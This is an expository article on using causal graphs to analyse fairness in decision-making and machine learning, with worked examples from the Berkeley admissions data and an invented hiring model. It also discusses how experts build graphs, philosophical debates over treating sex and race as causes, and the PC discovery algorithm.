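# Causal graphs for fairness analysis in machine learning, and the human judgement they need

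## What a causal graph shows that a comparison of groups cannot

A causal graph is a diagram with variables as nodes and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, without cycles. In fairness analysis, it shows how a sensitive attribute affects a model's inputs and output. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, whose influence on a decision someone is examining. Machine learning researchers began using causal graphs widely for this purpose around 2017, and most of their papers discuss a much older case about human decisions, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

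### The Berkeley admissions data

In the fall of 1973, Berkeley's Graduate Division admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and about 35% of its 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, 2025). Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large. But Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (*Science*, 1975) compared men and women within each department and found no significant difference.

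The six largest departments had over a third of the applicants, and the overall gap is wider there than on the whole campus. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reproduces the raw counts:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
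| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Women did better than men in four departments and slightly worse in C and E. The 14-point gap in the bottom row comes from where people applied. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, adjust for department choice. They apply each department's admission rate for men to all its applicants, men and women, and then do the same with its rate for women. The overall admission rate is 39% with the men's rates and 43% with the women's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

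A comparison of admission rates cannot show whether a committee took applicants' sex into account. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary universities. At the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the rest apply to arts and humanities, which admit 10%. The committee ignores sex. At the second, the committee ignores the department and adds 14 percentage points to a man's chances. The gap between men and women is 14 points at both universities. If the second committee's base rate were 45% instead of 10%, the admission rates would also match, at 59% for men and 45% for women.

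Adding a column for department is enough to tell the two universities apart, since the second would show a 14-point gap inside every department. Whether extra columns are always enough is a harder question, and answering it requires some terminology.

### Paths, mediators and confounders

$A$ denotes the sensitive attribute and $Y$ the outcome. The usual graph for Berkeley has nodes for sex, department and decision. A path is a chain of arrows from $A$ to $Y$, and this graph has two, one directly from sex to the decision and one through department. Department is a mediator, a variable that $A$ influences and that influences $Y$. A confounder also influences $Y$, but it is associated with $A$ for some reason other than $A$ causing it. A proxy is a variable, such as a first name, that $A$ influences, that can stand in for $A$, and that people judge should not affect the decision.

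An arrow from one variable to another means only that the first may influence the second. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence.

A causal graph lets an analyst divide a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The direct effect runs straight from the attribute to the outcome. At Berkeley, it would be a committee treating a woman's application differently from the same application by a man. The indirect effect runs through mediators, such as department choice at Berkeley. The spurious effect runs through confounders, and the attribute does not cause it, even though it is called an effect. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of software that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict reoffending, which labels non-White people high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White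 people. Race does not cause anyone's age, but the age mix may differ between racial groups. If age also influences the prediction, some of the 9 points are spurious. Any part of the gap that runs through the number of prior offences is indirect.

None of this determines which parts are wrong. The 1975 article itself described women as "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, conclude that one can still judge the Berkeley outcome unfair for that reason, even if every committee did nothing wrong.

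### A hiring example with numbers

A graph does not show how strong each influence is. The analyst specifies this by writing a structural equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and a noise term, $U$. The noise term is the part of the value that the modelled causes do not explain.

Take an invented company that rates job applicants. $A$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, $M$ is years of experience, $T$ is a test score and $Y$ is the rating:

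$$M = 10 - 2A + U_M$$

$$T = 50 - 4A + 2M + U_T$$

$$Y = 20 - 3A + M + 0.5T + U_Y$$

The noise terms are independent with mean zero, and $U_M$ and $U_T$ have variance 1. Each coefficient on a variable belongs to one arrow, as in the linear model in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018). Four paths lead from $A$ to $Y$: the direct one, one through experience, one through the test, and one through experience and then the test. There is no confounder, so no part of the gap is spurious.

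Men average 10 years of experience and a score of 70, so their mean rating is $20 + 10 + 35 = 65$. Women average 8 years and a score of 62, so their mean rating is $20 - 3 + 8 + 31 = 56$. The gap is 9 points.

An intervention replaces a variable's structural equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into that variable. We write $do(M = 10)$ for giving everyone ten years of experience. Under this intervention, women's mean test score rises to 66 and their mean rating to 60, while the men stay at 65.

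A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for one individual if another variable had been different, and $Y_{A=a}$ stands for "$Y$ had $A$ been $a$". Consider an applicant with $A = 1$, $M = 9$ and $T = 66$. Her predicted rating, with $U_Y$ at its average of zero, is $20 - 3 + 9 + 33 = 59$. Women average 8 years of experience, so her noise term $U_M$ is 1. The expected score for a woman with 9 years is 64, so her $U_T$ is 2. These two noise terms are particular to her in the model, and they stay fixed when the analyst changes $A$. If she had been a man, her experience would have been $M_{A=0} = 10 + 1 = 11$ years, and the remaining equations give $T_{A=0}$ and $Y_{A=0}$ in the same way.

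The answer for an individual depends on the equations as well as the arrows. Someone who accepts the graph but replaces the 2 in the first equation with another number will get a different $M_{A=0}$ for her.

### Demographic parity, equalized odds and unawareness

Most of the older fairness criteria need no graph. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute $A$, so a hiring model would recommend the same share of women as of men. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires the same independence among people with the same actual outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Unawareness means leaving $A$ out of the model's inputs.

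Hardt, Price and Srebro call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, attribute and actual outcome, that is, on how often each combination of the three occurs. Such a criterion is therefore easy to check from a sample, but it can also be met despite unequal treatment or violated without it. At Berkeley, men and women were admitted at different rates although the departments appeared to treat them alike.

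Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, construct a case of this second kind. A school system decides which teachers to fire, and the sensitive attribute is whether a teacher's class started the year weak (with low marks) or strong (with high marks). The system fires 5.8% of teachers in each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. Half of the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start strong, and half are in poor ones, where 80% start weak. In poor neighbourhoods the system fires 1% of teachers with weak classes and 2% of those with strong ones. In rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and 6.75% of those with strong ones. The two averages still match because only 20% of the teachers with weak classes work in rich neighbourhoods, where the system fires far more people, compared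 with 80% of those with strong classes.

Neighbourhood is the confounder here, and an intervention removes its influence. If every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13% of them; if every teacher had a strong class, it would fire 4.4%. The 13% differs from the 5.8% fired among teachers observed to have a weak class because the intervention assigns weak classes to everyone, whatever their neighbourhood.

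Chiappa and Gillam note that unawareness, or dropping the attribute, usually does not make a procedure fair, because other inputs may correlate with the attribute. In the hiring example, striking the term $-3A$ from the rating equation would leave women at 59 and men at 65, reducing the gap from 9 to 6. If an analyst instead fits a new linear regression of $Y$ on $M$ and $T$, with equal numbers of women and men in the data, the gap is 8.5. The fitted weight on the test score doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the weight on experience falls from 1 to 0.25. The regression restores most of the 3 points that striking the term would remove, and does so through the test score, which is the input more closely tied to sex.

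### When two graphs fit the same data

Separating the Berkeley admissions data by department helped, but the statistician William Kruskal argued that it did not help enough. In an exchange with Bickel, he pointed out that comparing men and women within a department is misleading if some unrecorded variable, such as state of residence, influences both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Technical skill could be another such variable. Suppose skilled applicants tend to choose engineering and tend to get in, and women apply to engineering only when their skills are very strong. The women in that pool are then better qualified than the men, and equal admission rates would be a sign of bias against them.

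Bhadane and colleagues worked out what the admissions data can establish when the graph allows a hidden common cause of this sort. If no arrow runs from sex to the decision, the data must satisfy an inequality in every department. The first term is the share of all men who applied to that department and got in, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second term is the larger of the corresponding shares for those who applied there and were rejected. The two terms must not add up to more than 1.

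The Berkeley data pass the test easily. The largest sum from the counts above is 0.32, in department C. Passing means that either a committee blind to sex or a biased one could have produced these figures, so Bhadane and colleagues call the question of fairness "undecidable" from this dataset. The data were almost certain to pass, because applicants were spread so widely over the six departments that no sum could have exceeded 0.45, even if every committee had accepted all the men and refused all the women.

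*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines unresolved discrimination as a path from $A$ to the prediction that does not pass through a resolving variable, meaning one that $A$ influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. The paper proves that no criterion computed from the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction can always determine whether such a path exists for the best possible predictor, or for the best predictor that meets equalized odds. This is true even when the analyst has recorded every variable in the graph and people have already chosen the resolving variables.

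The proof consists of two graphs, which Kilbertus and colleagues took from Hardt, Price and Srebro and interpreted causally. Both graphs have two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and an attribute $A$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In both, the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a number into a probability.

- In the first graph $A$ influences $X_1$, and $X_1$ influences the outcome. $X_1$ is a normal draw with variance 1, centred on $A+1$ with probability $\sigma(2A)$ and otherwise on $A-1$. $Y$ is $+1$ with probability $\sigma(2X_1)$ and otherwise $-1$. The second feature is $X_2 = X_1 - A$.
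- In the second graph $A$ influences the outcome directly. $Y$ is $+1$ with probability $\sigma(2A)$ and otherwise $-1$, $X_2$ is a normal draw with variance 1 centred on $Y$, and $X_1 = A + X_2$.

These different stories about the world have the same joint distribution, so no sample, however large, can tell them apart. Within each group, $X_1$ has the same distribution in both stories. In both, the probability that $Y = +1$ given $X_1$ and $A$ is $\sigma(2X_1)$, and $X_2$ equals $X_1 - A$. These facts determine the whole joint distribution. The best predictor also gives each person the same score, $X_1$, in both stories.

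Let $X_1$ be a resolving variable. In the first graph, $A$ reaches the best predictor only through $X_1$, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the second, the best predictor uses $A$ and $X_2$, so $A$ reaches it both directly and through $Y$ and $X_2$, without passing through $X_1$. This is unresolved discrimination. Any criterion that depends only on the data must classify both cases the same way, so it misclassifies one of them.

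The two graphs match only because the numbers in them cancel exactly. In the first graph an arrow runs from $A$ to $X_2$, but the two are independent among people with the same $Y$, because subtracting $A$ exactly cancels the influence of $A$ that $X_1$ passes on to $X_2$. Faithfulness is the assumption that such coincidences do not occur, so that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their example violates it. An analyst who assumes faithfulness, and no hidden common causes, can use independences in the data to rule out many graphs, and could rule out at least one of these two.

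The faithfulness assumption can fail, as a small example from Bhadane and colleagues shows. In effect, a committee tosses a fair coin for each applicant, and whether heads means "admit" or "reject" depends on the combination of sex and department. Every group in every department has a 50% admission rate, yet changing an applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Real committees do not work like that, and exact cancellation seems unlikely in data from ordinary life. But Kilbertus and colleagues observe that it arises naturally when someone designs a predictor, since one way to neutralise a proxy is to tune its influence along one path until it offsets its influence along another. Faithfulness is therefore least safe for a model that someone has already adjusted to be fair, which is the kind an auditor is likely to face.

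### Who decides what

Since the data can leave the graph open, people have to supply part of it, and they need to know different things. Plečko and Bareinboim put engineers on one side and domain experts, social scientists, policymakers and lawyers on the other, and complain that the two groups lack a common starting point. For the hiring company the work goes in this order:

1. Drawing the graph. Domain experts, here recruiters and whoever wrote the test, state what influences what. The applicants may know things the recruiters do not, such as why women arrive with two years less experience. The analyst turns all this into arrows and checks them against the data.
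2. Judging which paths are unfair. The company is accountable for the hiring, so the decision belongs to it, within the law and after it has heard from the people affected. No calculation shows whether a rating should reward experience that women had less chance to gain.
3. Measuring how much of the 9 points runs along each path. This is the analyst's job, and software does most of it. The domain expert still has to say whether a hidden common cause is plausible.
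4. Correcting the data or the predictor. The analyst sets out the options and what each costs in accuracy. The company chooses one and answers for it to the applicants.
5. Testing whether the result depends on the graph. The analyst repeats the analysis with other graphs that the domain experts consider credible. If the verdict changes, the company has to decide whether to use the model at all.

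## Drawing the graph by hand

Data alone can fit several graphs, so someone has to draw one using what people know. There is little practical advice on how to do this, and most of it comes from health research. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, screened more than 900 records for instructions and found eleven texts that gave any, none of which explained how to consult domain experts.

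### Six steps for the hiring company

The steps below follow the main points common to that advice. The invented company's variables are sex ($A$), years of experience ($M$), test score ($T$) and rating ($Y$).

1. Fix the decision and the population. The outcome here is the rating, rather than the job offer or later performance, and the population is everyone who applied. Selection into a population can create associations that exist nowhere else. Poppe and colleagues imagine a study of exercise and memory that recruits older people in care homes. A resident who exercises a lot probably moved in because of memory problems, while one with a good memory probably moved in because of inactivity. Among residents, exercise then goes with poor memory, even if it does no harm in the population at large. The company has the same problem if sex and ability both influence who applies.
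2. List the variables, including ones nobody recorded. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, advise making the list without regard to the available data and keeping each variable specific, such as "years of schooling" instead of "education". The company might add career breaks and motivation, though it has data on neither.
3. Order the variables in time. Experience comes before the test, and the test before the rating. Since a later variable cannot cause an earlier one, the order settles which way each possible arrow points. It also helps to tell confounders from mediators. In the exercise study, sleep quality before the week of exercise can be a common cause of exercise and memory, but sleep quality afterwards can only be a mediator.
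4. Ask of each pair whether the earlier variable directly causes the later one. In other words, would changing the earlier one change the later one if everything else on the list stayed the same? Four variables make six pairs.
5. Mark possible hidden common causes, usually with a dashed two-headed arrow. Career breaks can stay off the diagram, because the arrow from sex to experience covers them. Motivation is more troublesome, since it could influence both experience and the test score.
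6. Test the independences that the graph implies. If two variables have no arrow and no hidden common cause between them, they should be independent once the analyst holds the right other variables fixed. DAGitty, a free online tool, lists these implications for any graph.

### What a missing arrow claims

The company's graph has all six possible arrows, so it implies no independence and there is nothing to test in step 6. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than including it, so the lack of a test is less of a defect than it sounds.

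Suppose the recruiters insist that experience does not help with the test and leave out the arrow from $M$ to $T$. Their graph then implies that experience and test score are independent among women and among men. In the invented data, the correlation within each sex is about 0.89, so the analyst would catch the mistake immediately. Or suppose they leave out the arrow from $A$ to $Y$ because the raters say they ignore sex. The graph then implies that women and men with the same experience and test score get the same average rating, but in the data the women's average is 3 points lower.

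These tests can reveal that an arrow was wrongly left out, but they cannot confirm that an arrow in the graph is correct. The 0.89 could also arise if motivation affected both experience and test scores, and experience had no effect on the score. With few applicants, a real dependence may also be too weak to detect, so a wrong graph can pass the tests.

Six of the eleven texts that Poppe and colleagues found tell the researcher to start with few arrows and add more where theory suggests them. Two start with every possible arrow and ask for a reason to remove each one. The second approach fits better with the advice of Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, that researchers should justify the arrows they omit and need not justify those they include. It is also safer in a fairness analysis because, as Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues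 (2026) point out in *Causal Humility*, an absent arrow hides a mechanism from the analysis. A company that starts with few arrows can overlook a route for discrimination without anyone having to defend the omission.

An effect is identifiable if the analyst can compute it from the observed data, assuming the graph is correct. But if the company cautiously draws every possible arrow and adds a hidden common cause for every pair of variables, hardly any effect is identifiable. It therefore has to leave out some arrows and hidden common causes, and the claims that these are absent most need evidence.

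Published graphs often come with no justification for their arrows. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 graphs from four of the most prestigious medical journals. The journal articles gave no support for the arrows in 50 of the graphs and reported using expert knowledge for only 11. In 39 cases, the statistical analysis did not follow the graph. Some analyses left out confounders that the graph contained, usually for lack of data, and others adjusted for variables that the graph gave no reason to include.

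### Asking experts

Domain experts don't always draw causal graphs well. According to *DoWhy* (2021), a paper about a software library for causal analysis, they may confuse correlation with causation, struggle to choose the right level of detail, or not understand the system well enough.

The form of the question matters too. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) compares several ways of getting people to state their causal beliefs. Asking for numbers assumes least about how people think, but the number of questions grows quickly as variables are added. Free conversation is closest to how people talk about causes, and it may be enough to find out which variables matter, but perhaps not how they connect. Drawing a diagram is fast, but when researchers compared diagrams with lists of possible links, people's answers were closer to the true process with the lists.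 The researchers guess that people have to consider every link when they are given a list. This result favours the pair-by-pair questioning in step 4, though the task concerned a physical system and the result may not carry over to a personnel department.

Considering every pair of variables soon becomes a burden, since twenty variables make 190 pairs. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) proposes asking each of many experts about a limited number of pairs, then looking for the graph that best fits all their answers. Software can also propose arrows, as the next section describes.

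Most projects still rely on workshops. Rodrigues and colleagues ran one on online consultations, in which patients in England write to their doctor's practice instead of phoning or visiting. Twenty participants, among them patients, clinicians, researchers and health service managers, met online for two and a half hours. One group drew a graph of how online consultation affects the use of hospitals. The research team drew another from published studies. Together the two graphs contained 15 confounders:

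| Who named them | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | age, income, health literacy |
| Research team only | 6 | gender, reason for contact, waiting time |
| Workshop group only | 2 | English language level, digital literacy |

So the two sides agreed on fewer than half. Some of the disagreement may come from a lack of time rather than different beliefs, because the workshop group had only two half-hour sessions for drawing and never finished going through the arrows. The research team completed them afterwards.

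*Let's DAG in*, a paper on behavioural ecology, cites a report in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets. Their estimates varied widely and some had opposite signs, in large part because the teams put different variables into their models. This is only indirect evidence about graphs, since a team can choose its variables without using a graph. But if specialists differ that much over which variables belong in an analysis, a company should not treat one recruiter's diagram as settled.

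### Merging the answers

Rodrigues and colleagues merged the two graphs by keeping every confounder that either side had named. This rule is cautious as long as the variables are confounders. If someone mislabels a mediator as a confounder, the analyst will adjust for it and remove part of the effect under study. In the hiring example, treating experience as a confounder would remove the part of the gap that runs through it, and the company would look fairer than it is.

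*Building causal models in pain research* (De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful process. The researchers wanted to know whether poor executive functioning, roughly the ability to hold attention and switch between tasks, keeps people in severe chronic pain. Eight of them had a half-day introduction to causal graphs and a refresher, then spent two half-days drawing. They started with every arrow that pointed forward in time and kept any they were unsure about removing. They could not agree whether lifestyle was a confounder or a mediator, so they drew it as a mediator and planned to repeat the analysis with it as a confounder. The final graph had 18 confounders, whereas the five earlier studies they found on the topic had adjusted for between one and eight.

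When a dispute persists, *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* recommends drawing every plausible graph and checking whether one set of adjustments works for all of them. If one does, the dispute need not be resolved. If none does, the researcher should present each interpretation. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, a protocol for building graphs from published studies, adds a decision log that records the reasoning behind each arrow. The hiring company would benefit from keeping one, since an applicant who challenges the verdict will want to know who decided to leave out an arrow and why.

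### Including the people affected

De Paepe and colleagues also held a two-hour workshop with seven people who live with chronic pain. They kept the groups apart so that everyone would feel free to speak. The seven suggested 60 factors. Four of their suggestions entered the final graph: inconsistent care, pacing (spreading out activity), medication side effects, and trauma later in life. The weather, pets, social support and stigma were among those left out.

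The researchers made these choices in a third workshop without the seven, and published their reasons. For example, they left out stigma because a confounder has to influence both exposure and outcome, and they judged a strong link between stigma and executive functioning unlikely. This division of labour may be harmless in pain research, but it is more awkward in a fairness dispute, because the company that merges the graphs is also the party under examination. If applicants say that women have less experience because an earlier trainee scheme favoured men, the company would decide whether to include its own past conduct in the graph.

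In other projects, people from the community being studied do more of the drawing. For *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, members of a community advisory group went through the variables in causal order and stated which earlier variables affected each one. The researchers had first tested the questions on university students and employees, some without mathematical training, to check that they were clear. In *Relationships to land as a determinant of wellness*, a study of Indigenous people in Toronto, the researcher Jubinville designed the graph using the literature, her own experience as an urban Indigenous woman and birthworker, and conversations with community partners.

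These projects show that affected people name variables that researchers miss. For example, the research team's literature-based graph left out digital literacy, an obvious confounder for online consultation. None of the projects compared its graph with a known truth, so they are not evidence that participation makes graphs more accurate.

### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model requires much less human input. It is a template with four boxes: the sensitive attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. Arrows run from the attribute and the confounders to both the mediators and the outcome, and from the mediators to the outcome. A two-headed arrow joins the attribute and the confounders because they may share unrecorded causes.

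Experts only have to sort the variables. For each variable that precedes the outcome, they decide whether the attribute may influence it. If so, the variable is a mediator, and otherwise it goes with the confounders. They don't have to specify the arrows inside a box. With twenty variables, they answer 18 questions instead of 190. In the hiring example they answer two, and both experience and test score go into the mediator box.

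The arrows missing from the template still amount to strong assumptions. The template allows no hidden common causes between boxes, except between the attribute and the confounders. Motivation would violate this assumption if it influenced both experience and the rating. Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis would then apply here too, because equal ratings for women and men with the same experience could hide a bias. Sorting variables into boxes does not resolve that objection.

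Grouping also hides differences between mediators. Suppose the test favoured women, so that the term $-4A$ in its equation became $+8A$. Women would then average 74 on the test and 62 on the rating, against 65 for men. The indirect effect through the mediator box would be zero, so the whole 3-point gap would be direct. But women would still lose 4 points through their shorter experience, 2 of them because experience raises test scores. They would gain 4 points back because the test favoured them. Someone who objects to the use of experience could not see its effect in the grouped result.

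The template is enough when people would judge all the mediators alike, or when the first task is to see whether there is any direct effect. If they want to accept one mediator and reject another, they need the arrows inside the box. De Paepe and colleagues similarly use a single node for age, education, profession, first language and other demographic factors. They warn that this only makes the diagram easier to read, and that each variable should enter the statistical analysis separately.

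### What the node for sex or race stands for

All of this assumes that $A$ can cause other variables in the graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the usual graphs are wrong to assume this. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each structural equation describes a separate mechanism, so that one can change while the others stay the same. The hiring example relies on modularity because the intervention $do(M = 10)$ gives everyone ten years of experience but leaves the $-3$ in the rating equation unchanged.

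Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. In their example, a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, papal infallibility and belief in the resurrection. Under modularity, an analyst could send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass without changing anything else about being Catholic, including its effect on the outcome. They think this is a confusion, because the practices help make up the category, much as hydrogen and oxygen make up water. They call such relations constitutive. Unlike a cause, which comes before its effect, a constituent exists at the same time as the thing it constitutes.

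Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works in the same way. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is part of what sex means in our society, and drawing it as a separate effect of a bodily trait misdescribes it. They argue this by comparing sex with earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps cruel, but nobody would equate this with sex discrimination, because attached earlobes carry no social meaning. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and treated as a lesser type, rejecting them would become discrimination similar to sex discrimination. The direct arrow from sex to admission is therefore objectionable because of the same social patterns that the graph treats as sex's other effects. They conclude that the split between direct and indirect effects has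 little justification, and they propose diagrams of what constitutes a category instead.

If women in the hiring example had as much experience as men, raters might think differently about women, and the direct penalty of $-3$ might shrink or grow. This part of the dispute is empirical, and it matters more for predictions about a changed society than for an audit of one company, because one more woman with ten years of experience does not change what raters think of women in general. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, but they hold that the claims in a causal graph are about the category.

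Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They ask which theory of race could make sense of "if she had not been Latina". Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power made race what it is, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary race in that sense for one person while the rest of the world stays the same. The remaining theory treats race as a biological trait, which is easy to vary in theory, but this view is scientifically outdated. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that someone has to choose which features of the person stay the same in the imagined world, and that different choices can give opposite answers.

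#### Replies that change a name or a perception

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a bundle of narrower interventions, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. One example is changing the name on a job application, which affects how an employer perceives the applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this only moves the problem, because people do not agree on what they perceive when they perceive race.

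Kilbertus and colleagues, who also find interventions on race or gender hard to make sense of, separate the attribute from its proxies. They keep $A$ in the graph but intervene on an observable proxy, such as a name or a visual feature. A predictor passes their test if its predictions have the same distribution whatever value the analyst gives the proxy.

In one such experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The study showed that something was wrong without anyone having to settle what race is. But this method measures only the effect of the route it manipulates. If the hiring company randomised first names, it would learn how much of the 3-point direct effect runs through names, but nothing about what raters infer from a voice or a women's college, or about the 6 points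 that run through experience and the test.

#### Replies from 2024 and 2025

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid changing the attribute by using backtracking counterfactuals. This method keeps every structural equation as it is and finds which different starting conditions, or noise terms, would have led to a different outcome. The analyst decides which noise terms a person could have changed, then compares how much would have to change for members of different groups.

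The applicant from the first section is a woman with 9 years of experience, a test score of 66 and a predicted rating of 59. In this example, the company interviews people with a predicted rating of at least 65. If she can change only her experience, and her test score changes with it through the equation, she needs 12 years to get an interview. A man with the same noise term on the test needs 9.5. The comparison shows a disadvantage of two and a half years without anyone having to imagine her as a man. However, it measures required effort and does not show which arrow is responsible for the difference. It also leaves open whether experience measures merit or access to opportunities, a question that Bynum and colleagues raise about qualifications.

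Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is socially constructed and still treat it as a cause. They do this by describing the same situation at two levels. For example, a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. "Red" is an abstraction of crimson, scarlet and other shades. The abstraction is good if changing the shade and then translating the result into a colour gives the same answer as translating the shade first and then changing the colour. In their model, race is likewise an abstraction of lower-level features and social relations. Nobody can change race without changing some of these, just as nobody can turn a red object blue while keeping it crimson. They regard this as a normal feature of abstraction rather than a failure of modularity.

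This is the best of the replies because it answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann on their own terms. It also adds an option that Kasirzadeh and Smart's elimination leaves out, a constructed category that an analyst can still vary. But it does not specify which features belong inside the node. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them takes normative judgement, and that a single change of race can correspond to many different lower-level changes.

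The definition of the node affects the size of the direct and indirect effects. When $A$ in the hiring graph is sex as the applicant entered it on the form, the direct effect is 3 points and the indirect effect is 6. Suppose the company decides that shorter careers are part of what being a woman means in this labour market, and moves experience inside the node. Changing the node from man to woman then also removes two years of experience on average. With the test score held fixed, the rating falls by 5 points, and the remaining 4 run through the test. The total is still 9, but the direct effect has grown from 3 points to 5 without any change in the data.

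In *Fair Enough?* (2023), Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, several of whom work in data science at a bank, count the use of human attributes as causes among ten open problems for anyone who has to build fair systems. Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions to answer before using a counterfactual, including what the category is, why the designers chose that view of it and whom they consulted. The hiring company can write its answers next to the node before anyone calculates an effect.

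## Letting software propose the graph

Drawing a graph by hand can mean answering a question about every pair of variables, so many analysts let software write the first draft. Causal discovery algorithms infer all or part of a causal graph from data. A newer approach is to ask a language model to propose arrows based on the variables' names and descriptions. In the studies below, both approaches often made mistakes on the few arrows that a fairness analysis depends on.

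### How the PC algorithm works

The best-known discovery algorithm is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. PC starts from the independences in the data and searches for graphs that would produce them, whereas an analyst who already has a graph can test the independences it implies.

In a second invented company, sex and experience are independent, both affect the test score, and the raters look only at the test score. PC would proceed as follows.

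1. Join every pair of variables with an edge that has no direction. Four variables make six edges.
2. Test each pair for independence and remove the edge if the test finds no dependence. The edge between sex and experience goes.
3. Test the remaining pairs again while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. When a pair becomes independent, remove its edge and record which variables were fixed. Sex and rating are independent among applicants with the same test score, and so are experience and rating. Three edges remain, all of them ending at the test score.
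4. Find every chain X–Z–Y in which X and Y have no edge between them. If Z is not among the variables recorded for X and Y, point both edges at Z. Sex and experience were independent with nothing held fixed, so both edges point at the test score. A variable in this position is a collider.
5. Direct any other edge for which one of the two directions would create a cycle or a new collider. The edge between test score and rating must point at the rating, because otherwise the test score would also be a collider between sex and rating, and step 4 would have found it.

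Step 4 works because two independent causes of the same variable become dependent once that variable is held fixed. Among applicants with the same test score, the women have more experience, which makes up for the points they lose on the test.

PC recovers the second company's whole graph because that graph contains a collider, but many graphs contain none. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives the standard example of three such graphs, X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y. All three make X and Y independent once Z is fixed, and they imply nothing else that a test could check. If Berkeley's committees ignored sex, PC would find that sex and decision are independent within each department. It would leave both edges undirected however many applicants there were, because a graph in which the decision influences the department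 and the department influences sex fits the data equally well.

The first company is worse off because its graph has all six arrows. Even with unlimited data, PC would neither remove nor direct any edge, so all 24 orderings of the four variables would remain possible.

### How one wrong test spreads

PC makes four assumptions. Each variable must be independent of everything it does not influence once its direct causes are fixed. The data must contain no coincidental independences (faithfulness), there must be no hidden common causes, and every independence test must be correct. Averin and colleagues consider the last of these the most fragile in practice. Wrongly finding a dependence leaves a false edge in the graph, while missing a real dependence removes a true edge and can then cause errors in the directions of other edges.

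For example, suppose that in the first company's data $U_Y$ also has variance 1 and half of the applicants are women. Women average 8 points less than men on the test. But because the raters mark women down, a woman with the same rating as a man has usually done better than expected for a woman. After a linear adjustment for the rating, the gap on the test shrinks to about 0.3 points. The remaining correlation, called the partial correlation $r$, is only about 0.06 in size.

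The usual test for continuous data, Fisher's Z, finds a dependence at the 5% level if

$$\sqrt{n - k - 3}\;\operatorname{arctanh}|r| > 1.96$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $k$ is the number of variables held fixed. With 1,000 applicants, the left side comes to about 1.91 on average, so the test misses the dependence about half the time.

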